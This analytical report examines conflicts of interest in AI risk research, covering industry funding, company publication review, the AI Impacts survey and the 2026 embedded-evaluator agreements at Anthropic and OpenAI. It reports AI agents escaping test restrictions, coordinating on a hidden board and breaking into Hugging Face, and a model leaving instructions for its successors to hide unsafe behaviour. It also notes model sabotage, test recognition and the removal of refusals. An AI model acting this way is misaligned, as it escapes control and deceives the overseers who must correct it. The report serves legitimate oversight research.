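The comparison is strongest for public relations and events. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI, set up in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. Access Now, a human rights group, later resigned because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, had at least one organiser who worked or had recently worked at a big technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, which featured the heads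 of AI at four big banks.

The comparison with tobacco is much weaker on intent. Historians know what the tobacco companies wanted because they have read the memos. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such archive for technology companies, and say they can't prove an intention to manipulate academia. The products also differ, since cigarettes kill many of their users, while AI does a good deal of obvious good and its harms are often indirect and hard to trace.

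The comparison with tobacco companies understates how much researchers depend on technology companies for data. Doctors could compare lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers without tobacco companies' help, but researchers studying how an AI product affects its users often need the company's own records. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team liken this to a world in which only oil companies have data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

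Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Early readers had insisted that peer review was enough protection, but became more critical when they imagined tobacco companies funding research in the same way. The comparison is a reasonable way to make people take a conflict of interest seriously, but disgust at tobacco doesn't help them judge how much industry money affects AI research.

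### Newer counts of industry ties

Later researchers have counted papers instead of professors, with larger samples. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used funding acknowledgements and found that companies had funded 10% of the papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg counted papers by their authors' employers and covered a longer period. The counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

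| Count | What it covers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 computer science professors with known funding, to 2020 | Any past grant or award from 14 technology companies | 52% |
| Aitken and colleagues | 100 language-processing papers, 2022 | At least one author at a company | 44% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
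| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | At least one author at a company | 28% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | 295 social media papers | Recent funding, employment or collaboration | 49% |

Gnewuch and Ruas's figure of 10% is a lower bound, because authors don't always acknowledge their funding. The share in their data rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They warn that the fall may only reflect companies publishing more through their own channels.

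Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of language-processing papers with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 until 2018 and had passed a third by 2024. As an easy remedy, they propose that authors declare their interests when they submit a paper, which the field's main association did not require.

These counts show that company ties are common, and a panel that excluded everyone with such a tie would lose a large part of the field. But none of the counts measures risk research in particular, and a company engineer who publishes a faster translation method poses no obvious threat to what people know about risk. The counts also don't show whether company ties change researchers' conclusions. The best evidence on that comes from medicine.

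### Company review before publication

Researchers who work for a company usually need its permission to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal Google documents, reported by Reuters in 2020, in which the company told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. For certain topics, including the effects of AI, the scientists had to consult the policy and public relations teams first. Checking for trade secrets or private data is normal, but a request for a positive tone concerns how the findings will look.

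That December, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru, one of the paper's authors, said that Google had fired her over it. *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a report for a university ethics course, gives a second-hand account that includes Google's side. According to the report, Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it, and she asked for an open discussion. Google then announced that she had resigned, and the explanation that followed was that the work had not been good enough.

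Google and Gebru disagree on whether she was dismissed and whether the paper was sound. But even if Google was right on both points, it was judging a paper about a technology it used in its own search engine. A conference on fairness and accountability published the paper in 2021 despite Google's objections, with Gebru's name on it. The effect on people who stayed at Google is harder to measure. They had seen the co-leader of the ethics team lose her post in a dispute over a critical paper, and may well have chosen safer subjects afterwards.

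At OpenAI, the reported dispute was over economic research. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 the company was breaking up its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led, and moving the team's economic researchers elsewhere. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he had grown frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had also left. Gizmodo reports that the disputed findings included, for example, the number of jobs AI might replace, and that Cunningham moved to METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems.

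eWeek relays OpenAI's side through Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who reportedly told staff that it should build solutions to the problems it raises as well as talk about them. That is a defensible aim for a company, but a team that has to wait for a solution before it can publish a problem provides little early warning.

The evidence is limited. Both outlets repeat a single report in the magazine *WIRED*, which relied on unnamed sources. Without seeing the unpublished work, outsiders can't tell whether managers held back solid findings or weak ones. Cunningham's message is good evidence that someone inside felt pressure, but it gives much less information about what the public missed.

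Companies can also discourage research before there is anything to review. Four people who worked at Meta gave the US Congress internal documents about risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children in case it led to regulation. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, it would be a more effective way to suppress evidence than deletion, because there would be no findings to leak.

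This also limits how much the damaging findings that companies do release can reassure the public. Anthropic's report on criminal uses of Claude shows that a company will sometimes publish bad news about itself. Outsiders would need to know how much it withholds to judge whether it usually does.

### Undisclosed sponsorship

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. Of the 295 papers on social media that Bak-Coleman and West's team examined, 20% showed a link to industry in the authors' affiliations, the declaration of interests or the acknowledgements. When the team searched public records, they found that 49% had ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

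Some of these omissions look innocent. The most common tie was a past collaboration with a company's staff, which many academics would probably not think to declare. The team also counted ties to Google when the paper was about a rival's platform. But the search missed many ties. When the team compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors.

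Industry ties were also concentrated among prominent people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, but those with six or more papers in the sample almost always did. Editors had ties more often, at 34%. A horizon-scan organiser who invites the best-known names in a field may therefore assemble a panel with far more industry ties than the field as a whole, and this won't be apparent from the panellists' published declarations.

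Research with undisclosed industry funding can reach lawmakers too. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. The example comes from the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that investigated Google's payments to academics. Google replied that the Campaign took money from Oracle, a technology company with an interest in hurting Google. Abdalla and Abdalla find this reply ironic, since Google was arguing that a funder's interests are a reason to doubt research by people who seem independent. Google had a point about Oracle, but critics could make the same point about Google's own grants to academics.

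## The case that vested interests also exaggerate some risks

Organizations with a stake in AI can exaggerate its risks as well as play them down. A company that warns about the power of its technology is also advertising it, and any rules that result from the warning may most hurt rivals that charge less. Donors who want to prevent human extinction pay for research that treats extinction as a serious possibility. Critics of both groups say that some dangers get more attention than the evidence supports, and that this draws attention away from harms people already suffer.

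### Danger as a selling point

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The statement didn't commit them to any specific action. It may also have impressed investors, since a technology powerful enough to cause extinction could presumably also do a lot of commercially valuable work.

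This charge is hard to test because a sincere warning and a cynical one read the same. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes a case that fits it only partly, OpenAI's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI called Astra its most capable model and also its best aligned, meaning the one that best keeps to what people want. In one test of computer use, misaligned behaviour had fallen from 18.8% of outcomes with the previous model to 3.4%. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. It seems to have wanted the model to look both powerful and safe, whereas a company that used fear as marketing would probably have made more of the monitoring problem.

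### Rules that burden cheaper rivals

The charge that AI companies promote regulation for their own benefit rests on a clearer mechanism. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on their models and face questions about whether they can keep their lead, just as they seek money from public investors. He said they "don't have huge moats", so customers can easily switch to something cheaper. The cheaper products are often open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can run or modify a copy. Many come from China. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

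OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models since at least July. Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI governance at King's College London, sees "very suspicious timing" in the calls to slow frontier development. Von Thun fears a "safety cartel", in which the biggest companies decide what counts as an acceptable risk and therefore who can compete. He prefers something like the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

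A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. In an invented example, a new law makes every developer pay 10 a year for a safety audit. A large company makes 200 a year in profit and its small rival makes 8. The audit would put the rival at a loss, so it closes. If the rival's customers bring the large company an extra 15 in profit, the large company ends up 5 ahead after paying for its own audit.

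Beckstead and Ord expected companies to lobby against safety rules because the costs fall on them. The two arguments are compatible, since a company can oppose rules that mostly hurt it while supporting rules that mostly hurt its rivals. The large company in the example gains the same 5 whether the audit prevents a disaster or achieves nothing, so we can't judge the law by the company's profit.

The companies also have a point about open-weight models. Other people can remove a model's refusals, a process known as abliteration, and publish the result for anyone to use. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the potential for harm outweighs the benefit to security researchers. Von Thun and Loke both accept that the safety worry is genuine. Loke thinks the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety", which is probably right, though it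 leaves open how much each contributes.

### Donors who want to prevent extinction

Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Many are also longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" and draw attention away from the harm that AI already does. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates such harm.

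Their main objection is to the arithmetic. For example, a donor might have to choose between a programme that would certainly save 100,000 lives and one that would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the second programme would save 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. But a donor who also counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future would expect the second to save 100 million. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million reduction, and even a guess a thousand times smaller would make the two programmes equal for that donor.

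Loi and colleagues suspect that this method also favours dangers with short, simple causes. A less direct danger is that human rights abuses could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but longtermists pay it far less attention. They acknowledge that more research is needed to show how large the bias is.

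But donors' calculations don't always depend on future people. Shulman and Thornley argued for spending much more to prevent catastrophes, including those from AI, because of the risk to Americans alive today.

The paper also argues that longtermist concerns suit the companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to worry about profits if it doesn't. That was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because worry about losing control of AI now threatens the companies' business directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On his Substack, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of what followed. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and a legal group had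 sued it. At a Senate hearing, one senator asked whether to ban AI systems that improve themselves.

Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship as an example of donors' political influence. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, but Loi and colleagues don't show that the fellowship changed any of his decisions. AlgorithmWatch has a stake too, since it works on present harms and competes with longtermists for attention.

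### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The argument about donors has been sharpest over a survey funded by Open Philanthropy, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

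Respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

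In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Some researchers suspected that the effective altruists who fund AI Impacts had influenced the survey's framing.

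Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary. She answers the point about funders more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of that money also goes on paying respondents $50 each to raise the response rate, which would make little sense if she wanted a biased sample.

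The point about payments is good, but easy funding is less reassuring than Grace suggests. Critics could reply that a team with a different question might not find money so easily. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's theory of industrial selection also applies to donors.

Grace cites an analysis that predicts a response rate of roughly 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. Nearly everyone in Grace's survey estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and 58% of them, about 1,560 people, put it at 5% or more. They make up only 8.5% of the researchers she reached. If people with that level of concern were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 41%, and the true median estimate would be below 5%.

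Self-selection can distort answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question. But that audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, whereas Grace's invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Her best evidence against self-selection is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Such people seem unlikely to have replied to raise the alarm.

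Those who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were worried. The paper's figures for this group also conflict, since one table shows that 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, while another gives their median as 5%.

The wording is a bigger problem than the response rate. The question about loss of control produced a median twice as high as the one about disaster from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. Grace answers that, as far as she knows, nobody else has observed this effect, and that people who have thought more about AI risk don't give lower numbers.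 *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey by a partly different team, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

Grace also concedes that respondents may mostly have been thinking of something other than literal extinction. The newspapers therefore claimed more than the survey had found, and they left out many of its other results. For example, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Some of the alarm comes from AI Impacts itself, which subtitled its newest survey report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

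The results don't look slanted to please donors who worry about extinction. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently the next in the series, the median probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the researchers disagree so much that the median is a poor estimate of the danger itself.

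### Jaan Tallinn's overlapping roles

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Price and Rees. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Grace and colleagues thank him and more than 40 other people for help with their 2023 survey.

Tallinn's investment gives him a conflict of interest, but it isn't obvious which way it would bias him. Anthropic would lose value if research on extinction led to a ban on more powerful models, but it might gain if the research led to rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. Tallinn may also have invested because he was already worried and wanted a more careful company to succeed.

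None of this shows that anyone at the Cambridge centre changed a finding, and the centre has also had other funders, such as the Templeton World Charity Foundation. But overlapping roles make it harder to count independent opinions. If an institute, a company and a survey all point to the same danger, and one person helped with all three, they amount to fewer than three independent warnings.

### Staff who warn the public

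Employees who speak out often suffer for it, which counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also claimed that executives express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, which would mean the companies are playing the danger down.

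Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and often some shares. They may gain attention or a job at a safety organisation, but neither helps the company they left.

Mowshowitz argues that companies wouldn't discourage staff from discussing extinction if they wanted to spread fear. He writes that current employees face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic.

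Some AI company staff warn of extreme risks despite pressure to stay quiet. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These examples weaken the claim that companies silence their staff, but few companies would choose such figures to attract investors.

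People outside the companies also supported Coxon. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. People who have warned about AI for years have reputations at stake, but they have no obvious reason to raise Anthropic's share price.

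AI researchers in general would also lose if governments held the technology back. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity and 38% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The questions differed, so the two surveys don't measure exactly how far opinion moved. But self-interest is unlikely to explain why researchers want their own field to slow down.

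### How much a motive should count

A source's motive for making a claim affects how much weight the claim deserves, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate only slightly, to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the warning came from a source with nothing to gain, which was just as likely to warn about a real danger but raised a false alarm only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 69%.

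It is better to check the claim itself where possible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says predictions of extinction are often too vague to prove or disprove, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an attempt to make an AI-designed virus that kills everyone would probably fail, because making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly. Other biologists can test that argument without knowing who paid for it. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence on the other side because it showed that AI systems can escape the limits their developers set, though that is far from causing extinction.

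### Incentives by type of risk

One company can have reasons both to exaggerate a risk and to play it down. It may stress misuse when it talks to lawmakers about a rival's open-weight model, but say less about criminals who use its own. It may tell employers that its product can replace staff, but tell voters that jobs are safe. Polling that Mowshowitz quotes found that 80% of American voters expect AI to cause widespread job losses, which may give companies more reason to reassure them. The table lists likely incentives, inferred from what each group sells, funds or campaigns for. It doesn't show how strongly these incentives affect what anyone says.

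| Risk | Who could gain by overstating it | Who could gain by understating it |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms, such as discrimination and false information | Groups that campaign on these harms | AI companies whose current products cause them |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons | AI companies with closed models that compete against open ones | Developers of open models; AI companies whose own models criminals use |
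| Loss of control | Researchers and charities that work on it; AI companies that want to look powerful or burden rivals | AI companies that face a ban, a lawsuit or nervous investors |
| Job losses | AI companies that sell automation to employers | The same companies when they talk to voters and lawmakers |

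## The case for working with companies, and the terms evaluators get

People who favour working with AI companies say that researchers who keep their distance are more independent but know less about the systems they study. Companies often run their newest models internally long before anyone outside can try them, and they keep the training records and the logs of what went wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators in during autumn 2026. The companies and evaluators published many of the terms, so readers can check how much independence the evaluators kept.

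### What outsiders can't see

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders could see the attack but not how it came about. METR later worked that out from OpenAI's internal records, which nobody could have done by testing a product on sale. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

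Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, makes the general case for working with companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff might have used it for months, and a model that works against its developers could already have done harm, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model and how the company responds to an alarm. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

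Some warning signs appear during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider with only the finished model might never have seen these instructions.

Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument is still a good one, but it shows only that the evidence is inside companies. A company can overlook evidence in its own systems, so access is most useful when someone with no reason to ignore the evidence has it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

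An outside evaluator can also help a company convince people that its safety claims are true. A developer may have good evidence that its training was safe but be unable to publish it without revealing trade secrets. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could review the secret material and report only its conclusion. It accepts that developers know more about their own training than any outsider could. But detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, isn't central to making a product. A specialist organisation could develop that skill and use it at several companies, provided they agree to take part.

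Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass, and the score would mean very little. Keeping them private is harder for an evaluator who works in the company's office on the company's computers.

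### What METR found and published before the autumn

After working with AI companies on several reviews, METR began a pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is still useful because METR would have had to lie, rather than just keep quiet, to hide an important redaction.

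Cooperation didn't stop METR from criticising a company that had helped it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, using unpublished material from Anthropic. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research at an earlier stage than the company had considered.

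Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. This is evidence against the fear that a company will drop any evaluator who embarrasses it. But it is one case, and a company can more easily forgive an evaluator for finding a poor argument, as METR had, than for exposing a cover-up.

METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a lack of time can limit an evaluator. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit carried it out, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong,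 overconfident or hard to understand.

METR did this work without payment from OpenAI. Its policy is not to take money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because METR doesn't lose a fee if it upsets a company. But METR then needs donors, who may have firm views of their own. OpenAI also still decided how long the team could stay, and it allowed only six days.

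### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. The first step in his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, and he committed Anthropic to that step. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

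On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

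The Accord also seems to ask for less than Altman promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that while giving an auditor only a few documents and a meeting room. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its evaluators to the Accord when it announced them in November. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI may well have met the Accord, but suspects the omission means it is backing away from the stronger commitment.

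The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in public. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carried the story, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open. The main difficulty was that a company's most valuable secrets may also be relevant to how dangerous its model is. For instance, how a company rewards a model in training is commercially sensitive, but may also be why the model learns to cheat.

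On 14 October METR published its own proposals. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

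METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, meaning the design of the neural networks. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Not seeing the architecture probably matters less than it sounds for most questions about risk, since an evaluator can still study what a model does and how Anthropic trained it.

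The publication rights are the strongest part of the deal. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so in public without revealing the missing text. Anthropic therefore loses some credibility if it makes an unjustified redaction, although readers still can't tell who is right.

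METR's team of six also works apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may protect the team from colleagues who want to stay on good terms with the company. But it also leaves the team with fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is setting up three levels of access:

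- Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.
- METR, at the top level, gets employee-like access with similar publication rights to the middle level.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is at the lowest level, so Anthropic does have a veto over what it publishes on one of the most serious dangers. Some caution is reasonable, because a careless report on biological weapons could help someone make one. But an approval rule also lets a company block a harmless paragraph that makes it look bad. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights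 after the review.

Much of the public account of METR's terms comes from Anthropic. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That report will be better evidence than Anthropic's account of whether the access is as good in practice as the terms suggest.

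### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the longest stay. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

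METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on the study's scope.

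Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the agreements. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but Goodfire isn't well placed to judge a product it is helping to fix.

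None of this amounts to employee-like access. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." In its own post, OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a more modest claim than Altman's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

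OpenAI defends the limits on practical grounds. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. This defense has some merit, because an evaluator with a clear question and the right data may learn more in six weeks than one with full access but no plan.

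A fixed question is much less useful for horizon scanning, because someone must already have thought of the danger. Apollo's team will test four claims about subversion. If the next serious problem is something else, the team may have access to the company but no permission to investigate that problem. METR has a better arrangement because it can set priorities within its training run, but the run is only one part of the company. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

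The table compares the terms at the two companies.

| Kind of independence | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially; METR takes no payment for evaluations | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks |
| Career | The team works apart from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
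| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and questions; Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
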